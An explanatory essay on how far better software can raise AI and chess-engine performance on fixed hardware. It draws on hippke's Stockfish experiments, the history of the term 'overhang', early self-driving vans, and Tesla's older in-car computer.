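# How far better software can raise AI performance on limited hardware

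## How far better software can go on a fixed machine

An AI system's ability depends on both its hardware and its software. Both have improved for decades, mostly at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from each. One way to find out is to change only the software on a given machine. The answer also matters for the future, because the computers people already own may be able to run much more capable AI than anyone has yet written for them.

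In August 2020 hippke, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, published a test of this kind for chess that he had run in 2019. *Measuring hardware overhang* estimates that a modern chess program running on a 1994 desktop computer would match Garry Kasparov, the world champion of the 1990s. He contrasted this with Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which he read as claiming that growth in computing power had brought enormous gains while clever algorithms had brought a factor of two or less.

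Hippke ends the post by proposing to repeat the measurement in other fields, such as voice and image recognition, and asking whether software gains there would be as large as in chess. He expected that many problems would show "diminishing returns (or a cap) due to RAM restrictions and wait time". As an example of a cap, he said nobody could run a self-driving car on an Atari, however good the algorithms. This was a guess. His chess tests kept memory constant, which he said might be unrealistic for very old machines.

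### Algorithms, compute, memory and training

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem. A simple algorithm for putting a million names in alphabetical order searches the whole list for the name that comes first, then searches the rest for the next, and so on, which takes about 500 billion comparisons between names. Merge sort instead orders short stretches of the list and repeatedly merges them into longer ones, which takes at most about 19 million comparisons. It produces the same result on the same machine with about 26,000 times fewer comparisons, a software gain of a little over four orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

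Compute is the amount of calculation a program does. AI researchers usually count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. RAM is the fast memory that holds a program's data while it runs. Merge sort in its usual form needs room in RAM for a second copy of the list. If the list already fills the memory, the programmer can use heapsort instead, which rearranges the list in place but may need roughly twice as many comparisons. A better algorithm can therefore require resources that a small machine lacks.

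Many AI systems today are neural networks, which are programs with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers train them by having a computer tune those values on examples, rather than by writing out the rules for recognising a face or answering a question. Running the model means using the tuned values to produce an answer. Training takes far more computing power than running. A reader of *Cruxes for overhang*, a 2023 post from the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, guessed that OpenAI's model GPT-4 took about 10,000 graphics processors to train and could run on about eight. This is one person's rough guess, but hippke also put the difference at orders of magnitude. The same reader expected the gap to widen, because a model three times as large takes about nine times as much computation to train but only three times as much to run.

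A developer waits weeks or months for training to finish, while a user waits seconds for a reply. A machine may be able to run a network it could never have trained. Hippke thought it would be very interesting to train a chess network on a modern computer and then run it on a very old one, though the networks of 2020 were less suited to slow machines than conventional chess programs.

### What people mean by an overhang

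Hippke used two names for the shortfall in software he was measuring. He defined a hardware overhang as having enough compute but suboptimal algorithms. By the end of the post, he asked how large the "software overhang" would be in other fields. Elsewhere, very similar phrases mean quite different things.

The term "hardware overhang" goes back at least to December 2008, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, used it in *Hard Takeoff*. The essay argues that an AI able to improve itself could far surpass human ability very quickly. Yudkowsky noted that processors ran at two billion steps per second, while neurons fire about a hundred times per second. He concluded that hardware was far ahead of AI theory, and that getting the theory right could produce a sudden jump. He called this a "subtler sort" of hardware overhang, as if readers already knew a simpler sort, so the phrase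 may well be older.

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg considered the forecast that computers more powerful than the brain would become cheap, and that software of human-level ability would follow within two decades. Sandberg set out their reasoning in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If hardware is what holds AI back, the first human-level system would run on about the largest machine its makers can afford, leaving little computing power for further copies. If software holds it back, hardware would go on improving past the necessary level while researchers looked for the missing ideas, and once they found them they could immediately run many copies, or faster and larger versions. The late arrival of human-level AI would therefore be abrupt.

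Sandberg argued that software was the obstacle. He noted that since 1970 hardware had increased a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. The comparison is loose, since hardware and machine intelligence have no common scale.

The idea spread in roughly this form. Wood's *Future technology* (2011) reports a talk by Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, who expected the first AI to run on a computer several orders of magnitude faster than human-level intelligence requires. Muehlhauser and Bostrom's *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014) uses the term "computing overhang". Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, from the same year, has "hardware overhang" again, according to the chapter summary in *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for an online reading group. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines the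 term as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time the software is developed.

All these writers are thinking of a stock of spare machines. LessWrong's reference entry, *Computing Overhang*, comes closer to what hippke measured, since it defines the term by how much more efficiently new algorithms can use existing computing power. Its example comes from a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Between 1988 and 2003, computers became 43 million times faster at solving a benchmark problem in production planning. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000. This result concerns a single planning problem and does not show what gains to expect in image recognition or driving.

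More recently, "overhang" has acquired a meaning that does not involve better software. Zach Stein-Perlman complained in *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a LessWrong post of March 2023, that the term had no consensus definition. Friends he asked had given different answers. He suggested defining it as the extent to which AI developers could quickly scale up their largest training runs. *Cruxes for overhang* uses the term in roughly this sense to discuss what might happen if a government capped training compute and later lifted the cap. Developers could close such a gap with money and chips alone. Some forum posts also use "algorithmic overhang" to mean that hardware is ahead of algorithms, but some readers have taken the phrase to mean the reverse.

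Hippke's two terms keep these ideas apart if each is used in only one sense. A *hardware overhang* is a situation in which existing machines could support better performance than current software can reach. A *software overhang* is the size of that gap, measured as the factor by which better software cuts the compute needed for a given performance. People can measure it only in retrospect, once the better software exists. Nobody in 1994 could have said how large the software overhang in chess was, and nobody can work out today's overhang from today's programs.

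### Caps and diminishing returns

Hippke's phrase "diminishing returns (or a cap)" conflates three questions: whether a cap exists, how close current software is to it, and how quickly returns fall as software approaches it.

A cap is a level of performance that no software can exceed on a given machine. Every machine has one. For example, a computer with one megabyte of storage can hold only a finite number of different programs (the number has about 2.4 million digits), and at any given task at least one of them performs at least as well as all the others. Knowing that a cap exists is therefore less useful than knowing whether it lies below the performance people need, as hippke believed it does for the Atari and the car.

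We sometimes know exactly how close software is to its limit. Mathematicians have proved that no method based on comparing pairs of names can guarantee to sort a million of them in fewer than about 18.5 million comparisons. Merge sort needs about 19 million, so by that measure it has almost nothing left to gain. *Why AI may not foom*, a LessWrong essay sceptical of runaway self-improvement, notes that a program that is 25% efficient can double its efficiency only twice. For most AI tasks, though, nobody knows how efficient current programs are. The same essay points out that no general procedure exists for finding the most efficient program for an arbitrary problem.

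Researchers can estimate how fast returns fall without knowing where the cap is. The forecaster Tom Davidson asks how many times software doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. This number is called *r* in growth models. In his simple version, software doubles when the same compute can run twice as many copies of an AI. If AI systems were doing the research themselves, so that better software meant more research, progress would speed up if *r* were above one, hold steady at one, and slow down below one.

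Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* treats *r* and the distance to the "effective limits" on software as separate inputs. *r* depends on how much harder improvements become to find and on how much is lost when more researchers work in parallel. The model assumes that returns worsen as software nears its limits, but steeply falling returns don't imply that a limit is near.

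In an invented example, two game-playing programs, A and B, each gain 100 rating points when their machine's speed and memory first double. After that, A gains 50 points, then 33, then 25, with the *n*th doubling adding 100/*n*. B's gain halves each time, to 50, then 25, then 12.5.

| Doublings of the machine | Total gain of A | Total gain of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 150 | 150 |
| 3 | 183 | 175 |
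| 10 | 293 | just under 200 |
| 83 | 500 | just under 200 |

Both programs show diminishing returns from the start. B can never gain more than 200 points, whereas A will eventually pass any level at all. After three doublings they are eight points apart, which ordinary measurement error could easily hide, so a researcher with three data points could not tell which program has a limit. The absence of a limit may also be worth very little in practice: A needs 83 doublings to gain 500 points, and that means a machine about 10²⁵ times as large as the original. (If the machine stays the same and only research effort grows, the gains must stop somewhere, because the number of possible programs is finite. The early part of the curve still does not reveal where.)

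A new algorithm can also change how quickly performance improves with added computing. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky discusses an observation that people who study chess seem to gain rank in proportion to their hours of study, while a search program usually needs exponentially more computing to rise through the same ranks. He attributed the difference to the program searching through the game's raw possibilities while the human player worked with its regularities. If he is right, diminishing returns in one kind of program are weak evidence that the next kind will have them too.

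A flat curve also doesn't show how much the remaining gains are worth. In his essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern Branwen disputes the argument that AI must stay weak because many problems need steeply more computation as they get larger. One of his objections is that a small advantage in intelligence may bring a disproportionate return.

### Why forecasters care

New chips take time to design, manufacture and install, but a program can be copied in minutes. If a new algorithm does the same work with a hundredth of the compute, without needing more memory or adding delay, everyone with a suitable machine can benefit almost at once by running a hundred copies instead of one, or perhaps something more capable. In Muehlhauser and Bostrom's scenario, AIs spread across existing hardware this way until they outnumber people.

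If the new algorithm needs more memory than existing machines have, none of this happens until chips that can support it arrive. Hippke gave the example of older 32-bit processors, which cannot use more than 4 gigabytes of RAM and so cannot run a larger model. He expected similar breaks in future. If advanced AI depended on a new type of chip, the existing stock of older computers would be useless for it, and the overhang would be smaller until factories had produced enough of the new chips. A method can also be too slow for some tasks. A program that takes an hour over each answer may be fine for a mathematics problem, but not for a car that has to brake within a fraction of a second.

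In *Superintelligence 6*, another session of the reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant asked why developers would have left spare hardware unused. If extra hardware is cheap and helpful, they should already have applied it while their systems were below human level. Another participant suggested that the right algorithm might not work at all until it suddenly did, but conceded that the sudden change would then need explaining.

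The objection seems sound for training, where developers have every reason to use all the hardware they can afford, but it is weaker for running a trained model. Shulman and Sandberg's hardware-limited case assumed that the first human-level system would take up most of the computing power its makers could get. On the reader's guess about GPT-4, the processors that trained the model could afterwards run about 1,250 copies of it, so a developer that had used all its hardware for training would still have plenty to spare when training ended.

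Stein-Perlman argues that it is pointless to ask whether enough hardware already exists for human-level AI, because very little would be enough with arbitrarily good methods. He thinks forecasters should ask how much hardware developers are using and could use, given the methods of the time. One commenter replied that it still matters whether the field is only a few easily found insights away from needing far less compute. Comparing old and new software on the same machine provides some evidence on this, since it shows how much compute better methods have saved over a known period.

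## Working out what a machine cannot do: driving a car with an Atari

hippke claimed that no method could make an Atari drive a car. Comparing old and new software cannot show this. Showing it requires working out what driving demands and whether the machine can supply it. Anyone can do this calculation before writing any software, but it proves a task impossible only if it counts what every possible program would have to do. People tend to count what familiar programs do, which is usually far more.

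### Four budgets

Suppose a car has a camera that produces greyscale images of 640 by 480 pixels, at one byte per pixel, and a computer that decides how to steer and brake ten times a second. With a new image for each decision, the camera produces about 3 megabytes of data a second. A processor that cannot read data that fast must leave some pixels unread.

The computer must also have enough RAM to keep track of facts from one decision to the next, such as the car's position in its lane, the curve of the road, and where other vehicles are heading. Information that never changes, such as the program or a trained network's parameters, can be kept in read-only storage.

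A processor's clock speed limits how many operations it can perform for each decision. Each instruction takes a few ticks of the clock, called cycles, and the number of cycles available for each decision is the cycles per second divided by the decisions per second.

Delay must be considered separately from the rate of decisions, because a computer can make frequent decisions using old images. If ten processors work in a chain and each spends a tenth of a second on an image before passing it on, they produce ten decisions a second, but each decision is based on an image that is a second old. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a car travels 3 m between decisions and 30 m in that second. If its brakes slow it by 8 m/s every second, it then needs another 56 m to stop. A system that can detect an obstacle 80 m away therefore has 24 m, or 0.8 seconds, for everything that happens before the brakes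 take hold. If it can detect obstacles only at 50 m, the car cannot stop in time, however fast its computer is.

### The sums for two Ataris

*Measuring hardware overhang* does not specify which Atari it means. The Atari 2600 is a games console from 1977 and the Atari ST is a home computer from 1985. They differ enormously, especially in memory.

| | Atari 2600 | Atari ST |
|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | 1.19 MHz | 8 MHz |
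| RAM | 128 bytes | 512 KB or more |
| Size of one image compared with RAM | 2,400 times | 0.6 times |
| Cycles per decision, at ten a second | 119,000 | 800,000 |
| Cycles per pixel | 0.39 | 2.6 |

The 2600 looks incapable of driving the car. Its processor needs at least three cycles to read a byte, so in a tenth of a second it could read at most about 40,000 of the 307,200 pixels, even if it did nothing else. The ST can store the image, and because some of its instructions load many bytes at once, it could just about read every pixel in time, but it would have few cycles left to process them.

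In *Dynamic Monocular Machine Vision* (1988), Ernst Dickmanns and Volker Graefe, engineers at the German armed forces' university in Munich, cite a 1978 estimate that dividing an image into meaningful regions takes about 1,000 operations per pixel. Their own images had roughly 100,000 pixels, so the estimate implies 100 million operations per image and a billion per second. The microprocessors they used, Intel's 8086 and its relatives, mostly managed less than a million instructions per second each. In 1987 about a dozen of them drove a van down a motorway, with roughly a hundredth of the computing power that ordinary image processing would have needed by this estimate.

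### Reading only the pixels that matter

The van, a five-tonne vehicle called VaMoRs, ran software that processed only a small part of each image. Dickmanns and Graefe reasoned that the information needed for steering usually sits in a few small regions, often less than a tenth of the picture, and that two images taken a few milliseconds apart are nearly identical. Once a program has found the edge of the road, it can therefore search near the same place in the next image.

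Each processor assigned to the images captured a window of 32 by 32 pixels from the passing video signal and kept the rest of the image out of memory. The program laid a small pattern over the pixels along a few short lines in this window and looked for the jump in brightness that marks an edge. One pattern the two engineers describe has 14 active elements, each worth +1 or −1, so applying it takes only additions and subtractions. The program then compared the edge's position with its predicted position and used the error to correct its estimates of the van's motion and the road's shape. Those estimates carried forward everything useful from earlier images, so the program didn't need to store those images.

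The design of the road reduced the computation further. German engineers lay out motorways so that the curvature changes steadily along each section. On level ground, two numbers are therefore enough to describe the stretch ahead: the curvature and its rate of change. Dickmanns (2015), in *Contributions to Visual Autonomous Driving*, explains that he chose the Autobahn because it was visually simple by design but still of practical use.

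In the spring and summer of 1987 his group tested the van on more than 20 km of finished but unopened Autobahn near Dingolfing, where some of the lane markings were still missing. VaMoRs reached 96 km/h, the top speed its engine allowed. Dickmanns and Graefe report that it drove the route several times in various weather conditions. Dickmanns calls this about ten times better than any other vehicle steered by computer vision at the time. The comparison is his own, but he gives a plausible reason for it: most other groups spent many seconds or minutes on one image and hoped that faster computers would shorten the delay.

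The estimate of 1,000 operations per pixel may have been fair for the method it described, but it did not show how much computation is needed to follow a road, because a program can do that without dividing the whole image into regions.

VaMoRs also gives some idea of what an Atari ST might do. An edge search along five lines took less than 33 milliseconds on an 8086, and one along three lines took less than 16. The ST's processor is from the same generation and roughly as fast. It could run three to six searches in a tenth of a second, or fewer if it also had to update its estimates and work out the steering in that time. This might be enough to follow both edges of a lane at one or two distances ahead, though probably not at 96 km/h.

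Processor speed matters more in this method than a simple count of operations suggests. Dickmanns and Graefe note that most features move by only one or two pixels between successive images. On a processor ten times slower, they move ten or twenty pixels between images, so each search covers about ten times the distance, and the processor falls behind by a factor of a hundred rather than ten. Driving at a tenth of the speed removes the extra factor of ten. A small machine may therefore first limit how fast the car can drive.

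### Objects that appear without warning

The Dingolfing stretch was free of obstacles, according to *Road recognition and vehicle guidance*, a page on Dyna-Vision, the website about the Munich group's work. This matters because the window method depends on knowing where to look. Dickmanns and Graefe describe objects that suddenly enter the scene as particularly difficult, because the program may lack information about what they will look like or where they will appear, and it has little time to determine either.

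The system could still handle simple obstacles. In 1988, on a test track, the Munich group and Daimler-Benz showed that a large bus fitted with the same vision system could stop from 40 km/h in front of a stationary object the size of a dustbin.

Even for unexpected objects, it is hard to prove that a small computer must fail. Take a child 30 cm wide and a metre tall, standing 50 m ahead of a camera with a 60-degree field of view. The child covers about 3 by 11 pixels of the 640 by 480 image. A program that reads only every third column of every eleventh row, about 9,400 pixels in all, will sample the child at least once wherever the child stands. Even the Atari 2600 could do that in a third of its 119,000 cycles, leaving time for two or three more instructions per sample to tell a child from a shadow or a patch of fresh tar. The ST would have time for about ten. Nobody knows how to do it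 in so few steps, but these sums do not prove that it is impossible.

### A road-following network with 960 pixels

In *ALVINN* (1989), Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University described a neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van called the Navlab. He kept the program small by shrinking the whole picture to 30 by 32 pixels, rather than by choosing small parts of a detailed picture. The network also received a coarse 8 by 32 image from a laser range finder and one signal saying whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings. These 1,217 inputs fed 29 intermediate units, which fed 46 outputs. 45 of the outputs stood for different steering angles, and the van steered at the angle whose output had the highest value.

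Pomerleau trained the ALVINN network on 1,200 artificial pictures of roads. On new artificial pictures, it chose a steering angle within two units of the correct one about 90% of the time. It then steered the van along a 400 m path through a wooded part of the campus, in sunny autumn weather, at half a metre per second. Another Carnegie Mellon group's conventional program drove the same course twice as fast, but it ran on the Warp, a faster computer aboard the van, while ALVINN ran on an ordinary Sun workstation.

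Where the road forked, the network might give high values to two different directions, one for each branch, and its steering would swing between them. Pomerleau noticed no loss of performance on this path when he replaced the laser images with a constant image showing no obstacles.

Later versions took a single 30 by 32 image as input and drove on several kinds of road at up to 55 miles per hour (89 km/h), as Pomerleau reported in a chapter on training the system. The highway runs at this speed took place in light traffic, according to VisionBib's bibliography of the field, *CMU Road Followers, ALVINN YARF MANIAC*.

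The 1989 network has 36,627 connections, and running it takes about one multiplication and one addition for each. An Atari ST needs roughly 80 cycles for the pair, so each decision would take a little over a third of a second. At ALVINN's original walking pace, the van would move less than 20 cm in that time, so an ST could probably have replaced the Sun computer on the wooded path.

The 2600 comes closer to being able to drive a car than one would expect of a machine with 128 bytes of memory. If one byte is precise enough for each connection value, the values would fit on a 64 KB cartridge, the largest the 2600 could use. The program would not have to store the picture, because it could add each pixel's contribution to 29 running totals as the pixel arrived and then discard the pixel. The totals would take up 58 bytes. Time is the bigger difficulty. The processor has no multiply instruction,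 and a multiplication routine takes perhaps 100 cycles, so each decision would take about three seconds. At half a metre per second, the van would move 1.5 m between decisions. ALVINN aimed for a point 7 m ahead, so this might work on a wide, gently curving path.

However, something outside the console would first have to shrink the camera's picture to 960 pixels, which is already a good part of the work. VaMoRs likewise relied on purpose-built circuits to cut its windows out of the video signal. Any computer could drive a car if the camera did enough of the processing, so the claim about the Atari means little unless we specify which processing the Atari must do itself.

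### Three kinds of limit

A *proven limit* holds for every program, including those nobody has written. The 2600's RAM has 1,024 bits, and a 640 by 480 image can contain almost 2.5 million, so no program can store an arbitrary image there. Similarly, if a task requires the console to remember each road user's position and speed in two directions, at a byte per number, 32 road users fill its memory. These proofs are sound, but they apply only to tasks that require storing that much information. To prove that the console cannot drive a car, somebody would also have to show that driving requires storing the image or tracking a 33rd road user.

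A *limit of the best known program* holds only until someone finds a better program. The estimate of 1,000 operations per pixel set such a limit, and VaMoRs overcame it.

A *limit created by the task's definition* moves when people change what counts as success. "Driving a car", for example, could mean any of several tasks of differing difficulty. *Computer Vision in Road Vehicles* (Dickmanns, 1986) ranks roads by how much they demand of a vision system. Motorways demand the least because they have no crossings and admit only motor vehicles. In towns the system must watch for people who move erratically, and on country tracks it may meet almost any animal or human activity. The paper also lists stages of automation. In the simplest, the computer keeps the car in its lane at constant speed while the driver watches for obstacles. Dickmanns thought the technology for this was well advanced by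 1986. Later stages add braking for traffic, overtaking and route planning.

| Task | Atari 2600 | Atari ST |
|---|---|---|
| Store a 640 by 480 image | Proven impossible | Possible |
| Read every pixel ten times a second | Proven impossible | Just possible, with little time to use them |
| Follow an empty, clearly visible road at walking pace | Open, if other hardware shrinks the image | Probably possible |
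| Follow an empty motorway at 96 km/h | Beyond known programs | Open; VaMoRs used about a dozen similar processors |
| Drive unsupervised in city traffic | Beyond known programs | Beyond known programs |

Hippke was presumably thinking of ordinary traffic, where he is almost certainly right about both machines. But he claims a proven limit when he writes "no matter how good the algorithms", and the calculations do not prove one. The claim may well be false for an ST driving slowly on an empty road.

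### Tesla's older computer

Tesla faces a modern version of the question. From 2019 to 2023, it sold between 3 and 4 million cars with an in-car computer called Hardware 3, and its newer cars have Hardware 4. The driving software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), requires a person to watch the road, which Tesla has long hoped to change.

Hardware 3 cannot run the full current version, v14. Rob Stumpf's August 2026 InsideEVs article, *Some Owners Say Tesla's New FSD Update Is Causing Their Cars' Computers*, quotes Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, as saying that the older computer "simply does not have the capability" for unsupervised driving. Stumpf attributes this to memory: Hardware 3 has half the memory of Hardware 4 and about an eighth of its memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between memory and processor. *Tesla FSD v14 Lite for HW3 owners is rolling out now*, from the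 small technology site techAU, instead stresses the limits of the processor, which it rates at 144 trillion operations per second.

Bandwidth can be the tighter limit when a neural network is too large to keep inside the processor, because the processor then has to fetch the network's values from memory again for every decision. This also happens with large language models. With an eighth of the bandwidth and the same number of decisions per second, the processor can use a network only an eighth as large. Storing each value in half as many bits doubles the number of values it can fetch per second.

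Tesla used this kind of saving in v14 Lite, a smaller version of the software for its older cars. Stumpf describes it as distilled, which usually means developers trained a small network to imitate a larger one. techAU says it also stores its numbers at lower precision. Some owners have since reported that their computers overheat, sometimes reaching 102°C, and that the software shuts itself off above 90°C. These reports are anecdotes, and nobody has established that v14 Lite is the cause. If it is, heat would be a fifth budget to check.

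Even so, new software has apparently improved what the old computer can do. Stumpf's *How Much Quicker Is The Newest Version Of Tesla FSD?* reports a test in which a YouTuber pulled a dummy pedestrian into the path of three Teslas travelling at 23 miles per hour. The last column shows how far a car travels at that speed during the reaction time.

| Computer | Software | Reaction time | Distance covered |
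|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware 3 | v12.6.4 | 1.065 s | 10.9 m |
| Hardware 3 | v14 Lite | 0.675 s | 6.9 m |
| Hardware 4 | v14.3.4 | 0.450 s | 4.6 m |

On the older computer, the new software cut the reaction time by more than a third. The remaining difference from Hardware 4 could come from the computer, the fuller software it can run, or both. One amateur test with a single dummy is weak evidence for exact figures, and reaction time is only part of driving well.

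Musk's statement describes a limit of the best program Tesla has or expects to have. It deserves some weight because it is awkward for Tesla. Many owners paid for the software expecting full autonomy, and Musk has acknowledged that Tesla will need to set up small factories to upgrade their cars. The statement is not a proof, and it depends heavily on how Tesla defines the task. The same computer already drives on public roads under human supervision. By techAU's figure, it performs more than ten million times as many operations per second as the processors in VaMoRs, although its operations are simpler. Tesla apparently still could not make it drive unsupervised, whereas VaMoRs held its lane at 96 km/h on an empty road.

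### Making up for memory with time

A program can sometimes fit into an old computer's small memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them when needed, though it then takes longer to run. In *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (2025), the computer scientist Ryan Williams proved that any computation of *t* steps can run in an amount of memory proportional to √(*t* log *t*), a little more than the square root of *t*. The best previous general result, from the 1970s, needed memory proportional to *t* / log *t*. For a million steps, ignoring constant factors, the new result reduces the memory needed from about 50,000 units to about 4,500.

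The proof divides the computation into stretches, in this example about 220 of 4,500 steps each. Working out how one stretch ends requires the results of a few earlier stretches, and each of those requires the results of a few earlier ones. A normal program stores these results, but Williams's simulation recalculates them, using a method by James Cook and Ian Mertz that lets a program do useful work in memory that already holds other data.

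The number of recalculations multiplies at every level. If each stretch depends on only two earlier ones, a chain of 220 stretches can require 2²²⁰ recalculations, or about 10⁶⁶. At a billion per second, these would take more than 10⁴⁹ years, whereas the original program would have finished its million steps in about a second on an Atari.

The theorem also assumes that the machine can reread its input any number of times. In a moving car, the view changes within a tenth of a second, so the computer would have to store an image to reread it, and the 2600 has too little memory to hold one.

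## Swapping old and new software between old and new machines: chess

Chess suits hippke's kind of measurement because people have rated chess programs on known computers since the 1980s, but ratings alone don't separate the effects of software and hardware. The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays programs against one another on standard machines and publishes a rating list. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, the best rating on this list rose fairly steadily from 1984 to 2018, apart from a small jump in 2008. That year a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead, and at about the same time the association moved some programs from a 1.2 GHz computer to a 2.4 GHz one with eight times the memory. Both changes raised the ratings, but the list doesn't show how much each contributed.

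A swap experiment separates them by running a new program on an old machine and an old program on a new one.

### Ratings, nodes and the four combinations

Elo is a rating scale on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts their score against each other. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. A player rated *d* points above an opponent should score an average of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game. This gives 0.5 for equal players, 0.64 for a lead of 100 rating points and 0.91 for a lead of 400. *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* states that a player 400 points ahead should be ten times more likely to win than the opponent. Researchers can also reverse the formula to turn a match score into a rating difference.

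A chess program, or engine, chooses a move by examining positions that could follow, called nodes. Researchers can set most modern engines to stop after a fixed number of nodes, which lets them imitate a slow computer on a fast one. Node counts are only a rough measure of compute when comparing different engines, because one engine may do much more work per node than another.

Running an old and a new chess engine on both an old and a new machine gives four combinations to rate. If the new engine's lead is the same on both machines, the software gain does not depend on the hardware. If the lead is larger on the new machine, part of the gain comes from the new engine being suited to fast computers.

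### Christiano's proposal

In July 2021 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano offered a prize for an experiment of this kind in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* He wanted to know how quickly software improves when people put much more research into it. He divided progress in chess into better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. He thought public information was enough to separate better software from bigger computers, but not to measure the adaptation.

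Christiano proposed two matches. In the first, the old engine would run on its original hardware while the experimenter cut the new engine's compute until the two were equal. In the second, the new engine would run on its own hardware while the experimenter raised the old engine's compute until it caught up. As an invented example, he supposed that the new engine needed only 1% of the old hardware and the old engine needed 10,000 times the new hardware. In that case better software would have cut the compute needed at the old level of play by a factor of 100. The factor of 10,000 at the new level would also include adaptation, which would account for the other factor of 100.

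The match on old hardware could make software research look less productive than it is. Few people still try to write the best possible engine for a slow computer, so nobody knows how good one could be.

Christiano also asked for several controls. On the old hardware, both engines should have only as much memory as the old machine had. Opening books are stored lists of good early moves, and endgame tables give the correct result for every position with only a few pieces left. Experimenters should remove either one if producing it took more compute than the old engine's makers could have used. A third engine should serve as a check on the ratings.

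He promised at least $1,000 for any plausible version of the experiment and $10,000 for a clean one. A reader pointed him to hippke's earlier work, and he said he would probably pay $1,000 for it. To earn more, hippke would have to test old engines on new hardware, publish the raw data and control more carefully for memory and endgame tables.

### A 2016 engine at 1994 speeds

The 2020 experiment in *Measuring hardware overhang* put a new engine on old hardware, at least in simulation. Hippke took Stockfish 8, a free engine that came out in 2016, and limited how many nodes it could examine. He simulated 10,000 games against slower versions of itself and against older engines, then used published benchmarks to convert node counts into MIPS (millions of instructions per second) and MIPS into years. These are some of the ratings he gave:

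| Speed in MIPS | Rating of Stockfish 8 | Points lost if the speed halves |
|---|---|---|
| 139,814 | 3407 | 32 |
| 1,092 | 3181 | 56 |
| 273 | 3051 | 96 |
| 68 | 2831 | 160 |
| 17 | 2470 | 251 |
| 8.5 | 2219 | 309 |

Stockfish 8's Elo rating falls below Kasparov's 2850 on hardware slower than about 68 million instructions per second (MIPS). A 100 MHz 486, a home computer processor from 1994, runs at about 70 MIPS. Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat Kasparov in 1997, had 30 processors and 480 special-purpose chess chips.

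The largest gap Hippke found between old and new software was, by his estimate, slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or two to three orders of magnitude in compute. He agreed with a reader that Stockfish 8 could match engines from around 2000 with about 1.5 orders of magnitude (roughly 30 times) less compute. The gap is smaller still on 386 computers, the generation before the 486. He thought this made sense, because a very slow machine can't do much with any algorithm.

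The conversion from MIPS probably overstates the old machines' performance. In benchmarks of the next version, Stockfish 9, an AMD Ryzen 1800 examines about 47 nodes a second for each MIPS, and a 150 MHz Pentium only about 20. Hippke accepted that this reduced the overhang slightly, by roughly a factor of two, which is what hardware gained every 18 months. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, his rerun of July 2021, used node rates that people had measured on the processors themselves. These ranged from 1,000 a second on a 386 from 1989 to 71 million on an AMD processor from 2021. The overall pattern was the same, though the figures changed.

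Hippke also tried Leela Chess Zero, an engine that relies on a large neural network. On a 200 MHz Pentium it would reach a rating of about 3000, which Stockfish 8 reached with around half the compute. Leela gained slightly more than the conventional engines from additional compute, but it lost more when compute was scarce. He suggested that neural networks might generally transfer poorly to old machines, which would make the hardware overhang smaller than the Stockfish figures imply.

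### Old engines on modern computers

In 2021 hippke began the other half of Christiano's design by comparing two versions of Stockfish. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. In a reverse test, he cut Stockfish 13 to 375,000 nodes a move to match Stockfish 3 at 10 million, a factor of 27 based on only ten games.

Good desktop processors became about eight times faster at running Stockfish over those eight years. Stockfish 3 gained 189 points when given eight times the compute. Stockfish's developers, who test each version against earlier ones, put Stockfish 13 ahead of Stockfish 3 by 631 points, while a public rating list that compares many different engines put it ahead by only 379. By hippke's estimate, hardware therefore explained 30% of the progress on the developers' ratings and 50% on the public list's. Matches between versions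 of the same engine tend to exaggerate improvement, perhaps because the newer version is good at exploiting weaknesses it no longer shares with the older one.

To test a longer gap between old and new software, he wanted to use Fritz, a leading program of the 1990s, but early versions could not communicate with modern testing software. He instead used Rebel 6, another strong program from that period. On a rented server, he ran 1,911 games between Rebel and Stockfish 13, giving each the same amount of memory and no opening books or endgame tables. Rebel drew 18 games and won none.

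Rebel's 18 draws are worth nine points, so Stockfish scored 1,902. The ratio is about 211 to 1, which corresponds to a gap of 400 × log₁₀(211), or about 930 Elo. Hippke reported 941 ± 63. The margin of error is wide because there were so few draws. Ten draws would have given a gap of about 1,030 points, and 26 about 870.

Hippke rated Stockfish 13 at 3630 on this machine, which puts Rebel at 2689. On a 90 MHz Pentium, Rebel's rating was 2415. Stockfish on the newer machine was therefore 1,215 points above Rebel on the Pentium. Faster hardware accounted for 274 of those points, or 23%, and Hippke attributed the other 77% to software.

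This split is uncertain. Hippke appears to have taken the ratings of 3630 and 2415 from different lists, which may use different scales. He had earlier given Stockfish 13 a rating of 3544, apparently from the list that rates Rebel. Using 3544 instead of 3630 reduces the hardware contribution to 188 points and raises the software share to 83%. The amount of compute is also unclear. Hippke wrote that the engines examined 17.5 million nodes a move, which he took to be about 200 times what Rebel had on the Pentium. But the server examined about 1.5 million nodes a second in each game, and the time limit allowed about two seconds a move, which gives about 3 million nodes a move.

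His 2020 ratings for Stockfish 8 allow a rough comparison of all four combinations. The table's figure for Stockfish 8 on the Pentium is an interpolation.

| | 90 MHz Pentium | Modern computer |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 2415 | 2689 |
| Stockfish 8 | about 2950 | 3407 |
| Stockfish 13 | not measured | 3630 |

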